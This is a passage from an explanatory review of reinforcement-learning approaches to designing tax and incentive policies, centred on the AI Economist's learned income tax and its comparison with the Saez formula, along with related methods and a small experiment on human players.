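Both networks learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much a single update can change a network's choices. All the workers share one network, but they can behave differently because its inputs include each worker's skill and surroundings.

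The workers get far more experience than the planner. With four workers, one cycle produces 24,000 worker actions but only 60 tax years (two in each of the 30 copies). The workers' network also gets ten times as many updates, at three times the learning rate, which should help workers adapt faster than taxes change. Seven brackets with 21 possible rates each allow about 1.8 billion tax schedules, but a run of a billion steps contains only about ten million tax years, so the planner has to generalise from the schedules it tries.

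### Why learning on both sides is unstable

RL works best when the same action in the same situation keeps earning roughly the same reward. This is no longer true when the planner and the workers are both learning. Suppose the planner raises the top tax rate. Revenue rises at first because the workers haven't adjusted, so the planner learns to raise the rate further. Then the best builders learn to work less and revenue falls, so the planner learns to lower the rate just as the workers are getting used to high taxes. Each side is learning to respond to behaviour that the other is already changing. Both also try random actions to learn, which makes the rewards even noisier.

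Workers may also stop working altogether, which is a more serious failure than oscillation, where both sides at least keep learning. This could easily happen with the settings used by Zheng and colleagues. Each move lowers a worker's utility by 0.21 units, as does picking up a piece of material, and building a house lowers it by 2.1. The least skilled worker earns 10 coins from a house, which raise her utility by about 7.6 units if she has no money. If she needs ten moves to find one piece of wood and one of stone, she gains about 3 units overall. If she is untrained and wanders for 40 moves, she loses about 3.3 units, whereas doing nothing would have left her utility unchanged.

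A network with many experiences like this learns to do nothing. It is then unlikely to discover that work can be worth the effort, because a policy gradient learns only from the actions the network takes. High taxes make the problem worse. If the planner happens to try a rate of 100% in every bracket and nobody else has earned anything, even the efficient builder gets back only a quarter of her 10 coins and loses about 2 units. The planner also learns nothing useful from idle workers, because tax rates make no difference to people with no income.

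### Gradual costs and random taxes

Zheng and colleagues' first remedy is a curriculum, in which training starts with an easy problem that gradually becomes harder. In phase one, the workers pay no taxes, and labour costs rise gradually to their full level. (The 2021 preprint says this phase lasts 50 million steps in the text but 25 million in a table.) Phase two adds taxes and lasts another billion steps. The cap on the planner's tax rates starts at 10% and rises over 27 million steps.

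They combine this with entropy regularisation, the bonus for varied choices mentioned earlier. The entropy of a network's strategy π is:

$$\text{entropy}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid o)\big]$$

Early in phase two, the planner's bonus is strong enough to keep its taxes highly random. The bonus then weakens over 50 million steps, which lets the planner settle on the rates that raise welfare.

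Random taxes stop the planner from settling too early and also expose the workers to hundreds of thousands of varied schedules. Because the current rates are among a worker's inputs, the workers can learn what to do at 10%, 40% or 90%. In the notation used earlier, their network approximates the whole function $s^*(\theta)$ rather than its value at a single θ. When the planner later tries a new schedule, the workers can respond within the same tax year without further training, and the planner's reward reflects their response.

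Social welfare falls at the start of phase two, as taxes rise but are still largely random. The planner's objective starts to rise only when it begins to optimise tax rates, at roughly 30 million steps. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve its objective. One reason they give is that workers who have not yet learned to behave well distort the planner's reward. Even with both remedies, welfare oscillated substantially in early training before settling at a higher level than under the baseline taxes.

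These remedies need careful adjustment. Zheng and colleagues tuned the curriculum using both systematic and manual search, and a different economy would probably need different settings.

### Retraining the population for every policy

The planner and the population don't have to learn at the same time. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, use two nested loops instead. In the inner loop the planner's rule stays fixed while participants with freshly drawn random strategies learn to respond to it. The outer loop adds up the planner's returns over the participants' whole course of learning, adjusts the rule to increase that sum, and starts again with new participants:

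$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[\sum_{k} W(\theta, s_k)\Big], \qquad s_{i,k+1} = s_{i,k} + \beta\, \nabla_{s_i} U_i(s_k;\theta)$$

Here $s_k$ contains the participants' strategies after *k* learning steps and β is the size of each step. The random starting point $s_0$ stops the planner from relying on the habits of one population.

If the planner has access to how the participants learn, it can calculate the gradient through the entire inner loop. Otherwise, Balaguer and colleagues use evolution strategies, which run the inner loop with 256 randomly altered copies of the rule and shift the rule towards the copies that did well.

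They first tested the method in 12 two-player games, where the "planner" was one of the players and its objective was to maximize its own return. It matched the best alternative strategy in 11 of the games and did significantly better in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma. This shows that a player can increase its own return by steering how others learn. The tests don't show whether such steering improves welfare, because the planner's objective did not include the other player's return.

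The next test is closer to a policy problem. Four participants with unequal endowments contribute to a pool, which grows by a factor of 1.6. A small neural network then divides the pool among them to maximise their average welfare. With simulated participants, the learned rule did better than dividing the pool equally, randomly, in proportion to each participant's contribution, or in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they contributed.

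Dividing the returns in proportion to contributions already gives participants 1.6 coins for every coin they put in, so selfish participants will eventually contribute everything, and no rule can produce more than that. The learned rule does better only because it gets participants to full contribution faster. Under the proportional rule, with the learning rate that Balaguer and colleagues used, a participant with an endowment of 0.2 raises her contribution by only 12 percentage points over the ten learning steps. Whether speed matters this much depends on how long the policy will be in place.

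Balaguer and colleagues also tested the learned rule on people, using 236 groups of four recruited through crowdsourcing platforms. Each group played for real money, first in one game with equal division and then in a ten-round game under each of two mechanisms. They report that the learned rule performed consistently with the simulations, a result they modestly call "a basic transfer". This is encouraging because the simulated participants were simple gradient learners rather than behavioural clones (networks trained to imitate recorded human choices).

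However, the paper shows the comparison only in a graph and does not state the size of the advantage. When a player dropped out, a program made random choices in their place. Balaguer and colleagues removed these choices, which made up 39% of all responses, from the analysis. Removing them does not undo their effect on the remaining players, who had shared a pool with a program acting at random.

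The nested method also takes a lot of computation. The AI Economist goes through about 167,000 training cycles in phase two. If each cycle required 25 million steps to teach a new population to work, a run would take about four trillion steps instead of one billion.

### Planning one learning step ahead

An approach that needs less computation is to calculate how a policy will change what the simulated people learn next. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adds a planner to two-player social dilemmas. After seeing what both players did, the planner can give each one an extra reward or a fine. It is trained to maximize the sum of the players' rewards, not counting these extra rewards and fines.

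Ordinary RL has trouble here because the extras have no direct effect on the planner's objective. They matter only by changing how the players learn. The planner therefore maximises welfare as it will be after each player's next learning step, $\Delta s_i$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, W(s+\Delta s)\;\approx\;\sum_i \big(\nabla_\theta\, \Delta s_i\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{s_i} W(s)$$

The first factor measures how the incentive changes player *i*'s next step, and the second measures how that step would affect welfare.

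The Prisoner's Dilemma makes this concrete. In the version Baumann and colleagues used, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and her partner gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, cooperating costs a player 1 and raises the total by 2. Suppose a player cooperates with probability *p*, set by a single weight as in the public goods example, and the planner pays her a bonus *b* for cooperating. Her next step is ηp(1 − p)(b − 1), where η is her step size. The planner's gradient with respect to *b* is then:

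$$\eta\,p(1-p)\times 2\,p(1-p) = 2\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

This is always positive, so it pushes the planner to raise the bonus even while the bonus is too small to make cooperation worthwhile. Once *b* exceeds 1, the player starts learning to cooperate. But the signal is more than 600 times weaker at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5, so Baumann and colleagues' planner does best if it starts before the players have settled into defecting. It depends on responses that players are still learning, whereas the AI Economist's planner has to wait until workers have learned theirs.

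Their experiments covered three social dilemmas over 4,000 rounds: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. The players learned to cooperate with high probability when the planner was present, but failed to reach mutual cooperation in any of the three games without it.

The planner began by rewarding cooperation. When cooperation became common, it switched to fining defection, which was cheaper because defection was now rare. The amount it handed out fell towards zero, but the players still had an incentive to cooperate because they would be fined if they defected.

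Baumann and colleagues also switched the planner off after a certain number of rounds. Cooperation survived in some games but needed continued intervention in others, probably because the games have different payoffs. In Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too, so a temporary incentive can lead the pair to cooperate even after it ends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting as soon as the incentive ends.

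A planner with unlimited money could avoid the difficulty by paying each player an amount equal to the other's reward, so that both want the same thing. Baumann and colleagues therefore capped the extra rewards at 3 per player and penalized the planner slightly for using them. Their basic method requires access to the players' internal weights. If these are hidden, the planner can estimate them from the players' actions, but it still has to assume that it knows how the players learn, which is reasonable for software but doubtful for people.

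Players can also set incentives for each other, without a central planner. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives every player a separate network that determines how much to pay the others for their actions. One example is a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one player can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever at a cost of 1. Without a payment, neither has an incentive to pull it. If the first player pays the second 2 for pulling the lever, the first ends up with 8 and the second with 1.

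Simply adding "pay the other player" to the list of actions does not work well. RL credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same episode, whereas the payment may change the recipient's behaviour only after many updates. Yang and colleagues therefore train the payment network separately:

1. Everyone plays an episode, receiving both the game's rewards and any payments.
2. Everyone updates their strategy to increase this combined reward.
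3. Everyone plays again with the new strategies.
4. Each payer traces how her payments changed the others' updates, and how those updates changed her own reward from the game. She then adjusts her payment network, with a penalty for the amount she paid.

Baumann and colleagues' planner predicts the next update, while this method measures the effect of the update after it happens. Yang and colleagues found that measuring the effect gave better results. They also prove that two players using the method converge to mutual cooperation in a simple repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the gradients are exact. In experiments, the players consistently reached the best outcome in Escape Room and found a near-optimal division of labour in Cleanup, a harder game in which someone must clean a river so that apples can grow.

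Each payer still maximises her own reward, which can raise the total without dividing it fairly, as the 8 to 1 split in the example shows. A planner with a welfare function could choose a larger payment.

### Learning a model of the population

All these methods assume that the planner can test policies on the population without limit. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* addresses the case where trials must be limited. The planner learns a model of how the population responds and does much of its training on that model.

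The model predicts what will happen next from the current situation, the policy and an estimate of each person's hidden traits, such as skills or preferences. One network estimates these traits from the record of a whole episode. The planner must act before the episode ends, so another network learns to reproduce the estimates from what has happened so far. In each round of training, the planner collects some real episodes, updates the model, generates imagined episodes with it, and uses PPO to improve its strategy on both the real and imagined episodes.

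The clearest published numbers come from a test where the planner chooses sites for five facilities used by 32 simulated people, who differ in hidden traits that affect how they respond to distance and crowding. Dreamer and MBPO are existing methods that also learn a model, but without estimating each person's traits. PPO uses no model. The results are averages over three runs:

| Method | Final reward | Steps needed to reach 6.43 |
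|---|---|---|
| Social World Model | 6.62 ± 0.06 | 274,667 |
| Dreamer | 6.57 ± 0.06 | 300,800 |
| PPO | 6.55 ± 0.03 | 353,600 |
| MBPO | 6.43 ± 0.04 | 433,600 |

The new method needed 22% fewer steps than PPO but only 9% fewer than Dreamer, and its lead over Dreamer in final reward is too small to mean much with three runs. MBPO needed more steps than PPO and reached a lower final reward, so learning a model does not reduce the number of steps needed if the model is poor.

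In another test, the planner arranged four simulated people into teams without knowing which resource each could produce. The method again learned fastest and earned the most. Late in an episode, however, the model sometimes predicted people's next moves from their earlier behavior instead of their types, so accurate predictions were weak evidence that it had identified those types. When the researchers trained the trait network only on opening situations, where there was little earlier behavior to use, it identified people's types more accurately.

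The researchers also tested the method on income tax in Gather-Trade-Build, where it achieved greater equality than PPO at similar productivity. The mathematical justification assumes that a person with given traits always responds the same way to a given policy and situation, but the workers in this test were still learning. The listed training length was 500 million steps, far more than anyone could collect from a real population.

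The Lucas critique applies to such a model too. Collecting fresh episodes under each new policy helps correct the model, but only after people have lived under that policy. Training time also grows with the population, from 0.91 hours per 100,000 steps with two people to 5.25 hours with 32. For much larger populations, researchers use mean-field methods, which follow the distribution of people instead of each individual.

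### What convergence guarantees

In the AI Economist, training can stop when the workers' and planner's rewards no longer improve. This shows only that the algorithm's small changes have stopped helping, not that training has reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain from even a large change to its own strategy.

Learning can stall well before that point. This can happen to the public goods player from earlier, who contributes all her coins with probability *p*. If *p* has fallen to 0.001 when the planner raises θ to 0.75, contributing would gain her 3 coins a round. But her gradient is only about 0.003, so *p* barely changes and she may appear to have converged.

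One way to test for equilibrium is to freeze everyone else's strategy, retrain a single worker and see whether she does better, much as RegretNet searches for profitable lies. If she does, the population was not in equilibrium, but a failure to improve doesn't prove that it was, because the search may have missed a better strategy.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria in games like theirs are hard to analyse, so they instead show that repeated runs produce similar tax schedules. The median distance between two learned schedules was 0.15 within the same setting and 0.57 between different settings. A difference of about 6 percentage points in each of the seven brackets would give a distance of 0.15. The similarity between runs makes it less likely that the schedules are due to chance in the starting weights.

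However, agreement between runs does not show that they found the best equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt used by Baumann and colleagues, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player gains from cooperating only if her partner cooperates more than half the time. If both start with a 40% chance of cooperating, gradient learning leads them to defect every time, even though mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium and is better for both players. The AI Economist's runs all share the same curriculum, which could likewise steer them towards one of several equilibria.

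The planner can also get stuck, as in the earlier example where it starts at θ = 0.2 and never tries a value above one half. Neither side can gain by changing alone, because the players have no reason to contribute and θ has no effect when the pool is empty. The planner and the players can therefore adapt to each other without solving the planner's problem.

The best way to check joint training is to run it on a problem with a known answer. In a simplified economy where each worker makes a single choice, the AI Economist learned a tax schedule very close to the Saez tax, which is optimal there. Theory gives no optimal schedule for Gather-Trade-Build, so results there can't be checked this way.

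## Income taxes learned in a simulated economy and tried on people

In Gather-Trade-Build, researchers can judge a planner only by comparing its taxes with other taxes. Zheng and colleagues first did this in their 2020 preprint, where they also tested one learned tax on people. In a 2022 journal article, they repeated the simulations on more maps and against a stronger version of the Saez tax, the main alternative.

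### Where the coins come from

Coins enter the simulated economy only when a worker builds a house, which uses up one unit of wood and one of stone. Trade just moves coins between workers. Both materials are scarce because an empty source square has only a 1% chance of producing a new unit at each step. Houses are permanent, and other workers can't walk through them.

The market works like a stock exchange. A worker can offer to buy or sell a unit at any whole price from 0 to 10 coins, and the offer stays open for 50 steps. If two workers are already asking 3 and 7 coins for a stone and a third bids 8, the bidder gets the cheaper stone for 3 coins.

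Workers' incomes differ mainly because of their starting positions and their building skill, which never changes. In the preprint's four-worker economy, the workers earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. These values come from a capped Pareto distribution, in which most values are low and a few are much higher. For the article, Zheng and colleagues adjusted skills, the effort work requires and the value of extra coins until incomes under a US-style tax roughly matched those reported in the US in 2018.

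One coin stands for $1,000. The seven tax brackets follow the 2018 federal schedule for single people, with cut-offs at 9.7, 39.5, 84.2, 160.7, 204.1 and 510.3 coins a year. Each rate is marginal, so it applies only to the income inside its bracket. Under the US-style tax, a worker who earns 100 coins pays 10% on the first 9.7 coins, 12% on the next 29.8, 22% on the next 44.7 and 24% on the last 15.8, or 18.2 coins in all. The planner can change the rates each year but not the cut-offs.

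The article uses two kinds of map. In Open-Quadrant, passages connect four areas, which contain wood, stone, both or neither. In Split-World, water that workers cannot cross separates a half with both materials from a half with only stone. Zheng and colleagues ran Open-Quadrant with four workers and with ten. They also ran four versions of Split-World, each with ten workers, that differ in who lives in the half with both materials.

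### The Saez formula

Emmanuel Saez's 2001 formula gives the best marginal rate at each income *z*, in an economy where everybody makes a single decision about how much to work:

$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}, \qquad a(z)=\frac{z\,f(z)}{1-F(z)}$$

To see the reasoning behind it, suppose the government raises the marginal rate by dτ over a narrow band of incomes, from *z* to *z* + d*z*. Everyone earning above the band pays dτ·d*z* more, and the government hands the money back in equal shares. F(*z*) is the fraction of people earning below *z*, so 1 − F is the fraction who pay. G(*z*) is the value the planner places on a coin for people above *z*, relative to a coin shared equally among everyone. The transfer is worth (1 − G)(1 − F) dτ d*z*, which is positive if the planner favours the poor, because G is then below 1.

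But people inside the band keep less of each extra coin, so they earn less. The elasticity *e* measures how much less they earn. If the share they keep falls by 1%, their income falls by *e*%. The density *f* gives the number of people in the band, and the government loses τ on every coin they no longer earn, so the total loss is *f* · *z* · *e* · τ/(1 − τ) dτ d*z*. At the best rate, the gain from the transfer equals this loss, and solving for τ gives the formula. The term *a* is large when the band contains a lot of income and few people are above it, so a higher rate there discourages a lot of work and raises little money.

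A planner can calculate G and *a* from a record of incomes once it has chosen its welfare weights. It can't observe the elasticity, *e*, directly, and the tax rate depends heavily on it. With G = 0.4 and *a* = 1.5, the formula gives a rate of 50% if *e* is 0.4, 31% if *e* is 0.87 and 12% if *e* is 3.

Saez tax rates also depend on the shape of the income distribution, especially at the top. For the highest bracket, Zheng and colleagues calculate *a* as *m*/(*m* − *z*⁺), where *z*⁺ is the cut-off and *m* is the average income above it. With a cut-off of 510 coins and an average of 1,020, *a* is 2. If the average is only 561, *a* is 11, and with G = 0.1 and *e* = 1 the top rate falls from 31% to 8%. Skills in Gather-Trade-Build are capped, so very high incomes are rarer than in a true Pareto distribution. This makes the Saez tax there regressive, with lower marginal rates on higher incomes.

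### Recovering a known answer

Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in an economy that meets the formula's assumptions. It has 100 workers who don't trade or compete, and each chooses only how many hours to work. Their 2021 preprint lists hourly wages from 1.24 to 159.1 coins, and working reduces a worker's utility by 0.0005 × hours^3.5. Without taxes, the least skilled worker would do best to work about 14 hours and the most skilled about 96. These settings imply an elasticity of 1/(3.5 − 1), or 0.4, at every income. Utility rises linearly with income, so a cash payment doesn't change anyone's hours.

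The planner's schedule here came very close to the Saez tax, with no statistically significant difference in weighted utility over five runs. Both did much better than the US-style tax or no tax.

Tacchetti and colleagues call this result striking, but their review is not independent, because David Parkes is an author of both papers. Their summary also reads as if the planner recovered the formula in Gather-Trade-Build, where it learned something quite different. The one-step test shows that the training method can find the best tax when workers are independent, but it is much weaker evidence that the method does so when they trade with each other for ten years.

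### Gains over the other taxes

In Gather-Trade-Build, the learned tax achieved the highest social welfare on all six maps and under both objectives. These are its gains over the Saez tax in Open-Quadrant, as Zheng and colleagues report them:

| Workers | Inverse-income-weighted utility | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 8% | more than 12% |
| 10 | more than 2% | 8.6% |

These results are averages over ten training runs with different random starting weights, or five for the Split-World maps. The only comparison that was not statistically significant was between the learned tax and the US-style tax on equality times productivity, in the Split-World version where two workers of medium skill had the richer half to themselves.

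The percentages for equality times productivity are easier to interpret than those for utility. Utility has no natural zero, so adding the same constant to everyone's utility would change every percentage without changing the ranking of taxes. A gain of 8% in weighted utility therefore shows which tax did better, but not whether the difference is large.

Having no tax always gave the highest productivity and the lowest equality. In the 2020 preprint, the learned tax raised equality by 47% compared with no tax and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product of the two was about 31% higher. That product was also 16% higher than under the Saez tax, compared with 12% in the later article. Part of the drop is probably due to a better Saez tax, since the article used the elasticity that worked best instead of the preprint's estimated value. But Zheng and colleagues also changed the starting positions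 and trained for more than twice as long, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

### A schedule with a hump in the middle

In Open-Quadrant with four workers, the learned tax has its highest rates on income between about 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. During training, the planner also raised the rate on the first 9 coins. In the 2020 preprint, it set a high rate above 510 as well. By comparison, the US-style tax rates rise with income, and the Saez rates here mostly fall.

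Zheng and colleagues say these economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules, but standard tax reasoning can explain part of the hump. Suppose the rate is 60% between 39.5 and 160.7 coins and 10% from there to 510.3. A builder who earns 300 coins pays about 73 coins on the income taxed at 60%, whether or not she builds another house. If she builds one, she keeps 90% of what it adds to her income, so the tax takes a lot from her without much affecting her decision to build. Workers whose incomes end inside the hump have less reason to earn more, because they lose 60% of each extra coin.

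The simulated incomes fit this reasoning. Compared with the other taxes, at least 64% more yearly incomes fell between 204 and 510 coins, where the rate was low, and 92% fewer fell above 510. The most skilled worker transferred 46% more to the others, and equality was at least 9% higher.

The best schedule also varied between economies. In Open-Quadrant, the two objectives led to similar schedules with four workers but different ones with ten. In Split-World, when the objective was equality times productivity, the planner taxed income from 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than income below 84 if the two best builders lived where they had access to both materials, and at higher rates if they didn't.

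Zheng and colleagues take this variety as evidence that their method adapts to circumstances. It is also a reason for caution, because a government does not know its economy exactly, and a tax schedule that depends on where two people live could do badly if such details are wrong in the simulation.

### Builders, gatherers and a tax that reaches both

Simulated workers learned to specialise without being assigned roles. In an example from the 2020 preprint, the least skilled worker only collected wood and the next only collected stone, and both sold what they found. The most skilled worker bought these materials and built houses almost full time. The remaining worker built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling.

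Workers specialize because a house earns more for a skilled builder. Suppose wood and stone each sell for 7 coins. The least skilled worker can turn one of each into a house for 11.3 coins, or sell them for 14 and avoid the labour of building. The most skilled worker can buy the materials for 14 and earn 22.2 from the house, a profit of 8.2 coins without gathering anything.

Zheng and colleagues present specialisation as a sign that the simulation captures something about real economies. But in the article's version of Open-Quadrant, the starting positions push workers towards specialising. The least skilled start in the area with wood, the next group in the area with stone, and the most skilled in the area with neither. The preprint's result is stronger evidence because its workers started at random positions.

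Taxes affect how far workers specialise. In the preprint, the best builder gathered more materials under the Saez tax and bought less from the other workers, who also gathered less. The builder therefore built less, which lowered productivity. Under the learned tax, the builder bought more, so low-skilled workers gained from the building through trade as well as cash payments. In the article, low-skilled workers earned 9% more from trading under the learned tax.

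### Moving income between years

High earners also learned to lower their taxes by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming. It differs from evasion because workers in the simulation cannot hide income.

Concentrating income in one year lowers a worker's total tax whenever marginal rates fall as income rises. If the rate is 50% on the first 160 coins each year and 10% on anything above, a builder who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80 each time, or 160 in total. If she earns nothing in the first year and 320 in the second, she pays 80 plus 16, or 96. Workers can shift income this way because only coins count as income, so a builder can stockpile wood and stone in one year and build in the next.

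If the two rates were reversed, she would pay 32 coins by spreading her income evenly and 96 by bunching it. This is why workers did not game the US-style tax, whose rates always rise with income, although they gamed both the learned tax and the Saez tax.

The learned tax lost revenue as gaming increased, but it still collected the most overall. This is some evidence of robustness, because the planner trained alongside workers who were looking for ways to pay less. But those workers could only use the tricks that Gather-Trade-Build allows. Real taxpayers have others, such as moving income to a spouse or a company.

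### Why the formula worked best with the wrong elasticity

To use the Saez formula in Gather-Trade-Build, Zheng and colleagues needed the elasticity of income. They first estimated it in the usual way. They trained workers under a range of flat taxes, recorded total income Z at each rate τ, and fitted a straight line:

$$\log Z = e\,\log(1-\tau)+\text{constant}$$

In the four-worker Open-Quadrant economy, the slope was about 0.87, so total income falls by about 45% if workers keep half of each coin instead of all of it.

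They then tried many values of *e* in the formula, retrained the workers under each resulting tax, and compared social welfare. The best value was about 3 for both objectives. This is far too high to describe the workers' behaviour, since it would mean that the same 50% tax cuts total income by almost 88%, which did not happen under the flat taxes. It worked because a higher elasticity lowers the formula's tax rates, which were otherwise too high.

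The main reason they give is that workers affect each other's incomes. At the prices in the example above, if a higher tax leads the best builder to build one fewer house, her income falls by 8.2 coins. The gatherers, whose incomes count most in the planner's objective, lose 14. In the simulations, as the rate on income from 204 to 510 coins rose, the best builder bought less, the price of materials fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, even though neither earned enough to pay that rate.

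The regression captures these losses in total income when everyone's rate rises together. But the formula applies the resulting estimate to one bracket at a time, as if only people in that bracket would respond. Raising *e* to 3 lowers every rate, which corrects for this only roughly because the losses depend on which bracket is taxed.

Tax gaming may also contribute to the mismatch. Workers can lower their total tax by moving income between years under the Saez tax, where rates fall with income, but not under a flat tax, so an estimate from flat taxes leaves this response out. Zheng and colleagues call interactions a key factor but don't measure how much each cause contributes. Repeating the comparison with trading switched off would be a direct way to measure this.

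Searching for the best elasticity gave the Saez tax an advantage, because no real government could try dozens of tax systems on its citizens and keep the best. A government that followed the textbook would use an elasticity of about 0.87 and get a worse result. However, the planner had the same advantage, because it learned from millions of simulated tax years.

### How fair was the comparison?

The results show that one formula does not give the best tax in a game that breaks several of its assumptions. The journal article's claim that they show analytical methods fail to account for all the relevant aspects of an economy is too broad. The formula assumes that workers make a single decision and don't affect each other, but these workers make 1,000 decisions and trade. As used here, it also omits the effect of cash payments on work. This didn't matter in the one-step economy, but in Gather-Trade-Build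 an extra coin is worth less to workers who already have more, so a payment reduces their reason to work.

The formula also had a slightly different objective. Its welfare weights favour people with low incomes, but it does not maximise equality times productivity. In the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the formula tended to improve that measure anyway. The article's search chose the best elasticity for each objective, but this adjusts only one number, whereas the neural network could adjust every tax rate separately.

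Another difficulty is that the populations are tiny. With four workers, the bracket from 204 to 510 coins affects only one person directly. The schedule is formally the same for everyone, but because the planner's inputs include what each worker earned last year, it can in practice set a rate for one particular builder, which no income tax on millions of people can do. The Saez formula, by contrast, relies on a smooth distribution of incomes, which four people can't provide even over many episodes.

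One builder who buys most of the wood and stone also has unusual power over prices. In a larger economy, many builders would compete for materials, and one builder's decision would hardly matter. Taxing all of them could still lower demand for materials, so the effect on gatherers might remain. The learned tax's lead over the Saez tax was smaller with ten workers than with four, especially on weighted utility, but two population sizes are too few to establish a trend.

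The fixed brackets probably matter less, because every tax in the comparison used them. But they limit what "optimal" can mean, as Zheng and colleagues say, since a schedule with other cut-offs might do better than any in the study. They may also slightly handicap the Saez tax, which should vary smoothly with income, because Zheng and colleagues had to average its rates within each of the seven brackets.

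It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the schedule and how much from adjusting it. The planner can respond each year to the market and to what workers own, whereas the Saez tax uses only incomes and a fixed elasticity. It would be useful to compare the planner with the best seven fixed rates that an ordinary computer search could find for the same simulated workers. If those rates did nearly as well, the neural network would add little beyond access to the simulation. The preprint reports two simpler alternatives, complete redistribution of income and a planner that sets taxes by a linear formula. Both did much worse, but neither is a search over fixed rates.

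### The Camelback experiment

In the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax on people in the US, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Groups of four played a version of the game in a web browser. Each group was due to play four five-minute episodes in random order, one each under no tax, the US-style tax, the Saez tax and the learned tax. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, paid at 6 cents per unit of utility. The average payment was $11.26 for about half an hour.

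The researchers simplified the game for human players. They switched off trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. They removed the labour cost of moving and gathering, and raised the cost of building by 50% to compensate. They also lengthened each episode from 1,000 steps to 3,000 to give people time to react. People still produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided all the income cut-offs by three to keep every tax bracket in use. The hump in the learned tax then covered incomes from about 13 to 54 coins.

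Each tax's rates stayed fixed throughout the experiment. For the learned tax, the researchers used a schedule they named "Camelback", after the shape formed by its high rates in the middle. They chose it from several learned taxes that had done at least as well as the baselines in simulation, though Camelback was only competitive with the Saez tax. The planner that achieved the 16% lead in simulation could adjust its rates each year, so the experiment did not test that result on people.

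The participants played in two batches:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58 | 57 |
| Episodes played | 57 | 68 |
| Episodes left out of the analysis | 6 | 8 |
| Groups | re-formed from whoever was available | same four people throughout |
| Published measure | equality × productivity | inverse-income-weighted welfare |
| Result for Camelback | similar to the Saez tax | significantly better than all three baselines |

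In the first batch, the preprint's text says Camelback also did better than the US-style tax and no tax. But the caption to the results reports statistical significance only for the comparison with no tax, and describes Camelback as competitive with the US-style tax. The more impressive result is that a tax learned in a simulation, with no retraining on human behaviour, produced higher welfare among people than a leading formula did, at least by a measure that gives most weight to the poorest player.

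These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Each measure comes from a different batch, so neither finding has been replicated. In the second batch, 68 episodes make at most 17 complete groups, a small sample for comparing four taxes when productivity varied so much. The analysis of the first batch treats each participant as a separate observation, but equality times productivity is measured for the whole group. The same episode can therefore count up to four times, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

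Another concern is that Zheng and colleagues excluded every episode in which the group earned less than 1,000 coins in total. They reasonably wanted to remove episodes where participants had lost their connection or stopped moving, but total earnings were also one of the experiment's outcomes. If a tax discouraged people so much that a group earned under 1,000 coins, this rule would remove the evidence. A breakdown of the exclusions by tax would show whether the rule favoured one tax, but the preprint gives only the overall rates, 11% of episodes in the first batch and 12% in the second.

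The way the researchers selected Camelback may also have helped it. According to a footnote, learned taxes with more random rates "did not generalize as well" in this kind of transfer, which suggests that the researchers tried some of them on people before choosing Camelback. If so, its success partly reflects a choice made after seeing human results, and a fair test would need new participants and a schedule chosen in advance.

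The screen also showed participants how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax year. Zheng and colleagues say this made the game easier to understand and the results less variable, but it also did the hardest part of the calculation for them. Without this help, someone facing an unfamiliar tax with a hump in the middle might misjudge what the next hour of work is worth, and the experiment gives little information about how often that would happen.

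Because players couldn't trade, the experiment could not test the simulation's most interesting finding, that a high tax on the best builder could reduce what she paid gatherers. Less skilled players had to build for themselves or rely on the cash payments. Some people also behaved in ways that the simulated workers had not, such as using houses to block off materials or trap others in a corner. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading partly explains this, since players who can't buy materials have more reason to keep others away from them.

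The main text of the 2022 article does not repeat the experiment and reports results only from simulated workers. In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues had called the transfer to people encouraging and seen potential for real-world use. In the article, they say future research should address robustness to the gap between simulation and reality, calibration to real data, and more realistic models of human behaviour. They say that their conclusions from Gather-Trade-Build "are not meant to be applied in the real world".

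## Larger economies, real data and language-model households

Researchers have tried three ways to add the realism that Zheng and colleagues called for: a standard macroeconomic model, a simulation fitted to records of the COVID-19 pandemic, and workers controlled by language models.

All three use real data, but for different purposes. The data can set the starting conditions, such as who owns how much, or the strength of a response, such as how far unemployment rises when shops close. Neither use shows that the simulated economy would react to a new policy as a real one does. To test this, researchers have to compare the simulation's predictions with what happened after a real policy changed, which is called external validation. Most published evidence comes from internal checks, which test whether training worked and which policy did best inside the simulation.

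### Savings, wages and luck in TaxAI

Macroeconomists who study inequality often use a Bewley–Aiyagari model, in which, unlike in Gather-Trade-Build, firms pay wages and savings earn interest. Each household's earning power rises and falls, and households can't buy insurance against this, so they can protect themselves only by saving. Lucky households build up wealth and unlucky ones run it down.

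Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TaxAI*, turned this model into a training ground for RL. A household's income in year *t* is

$$i_t = W_t\,e_t\,h_t + r\,a_t$$

where $W_t$ is the wage rate, $e_t$ the household's productivity, $h_t$ its hours, $a_t$ its savings and *r* the interest rate. Each year it chooses how long to work and what share of its money to save. It cannot borrow. Its reward rises with consumption and falls with hours.

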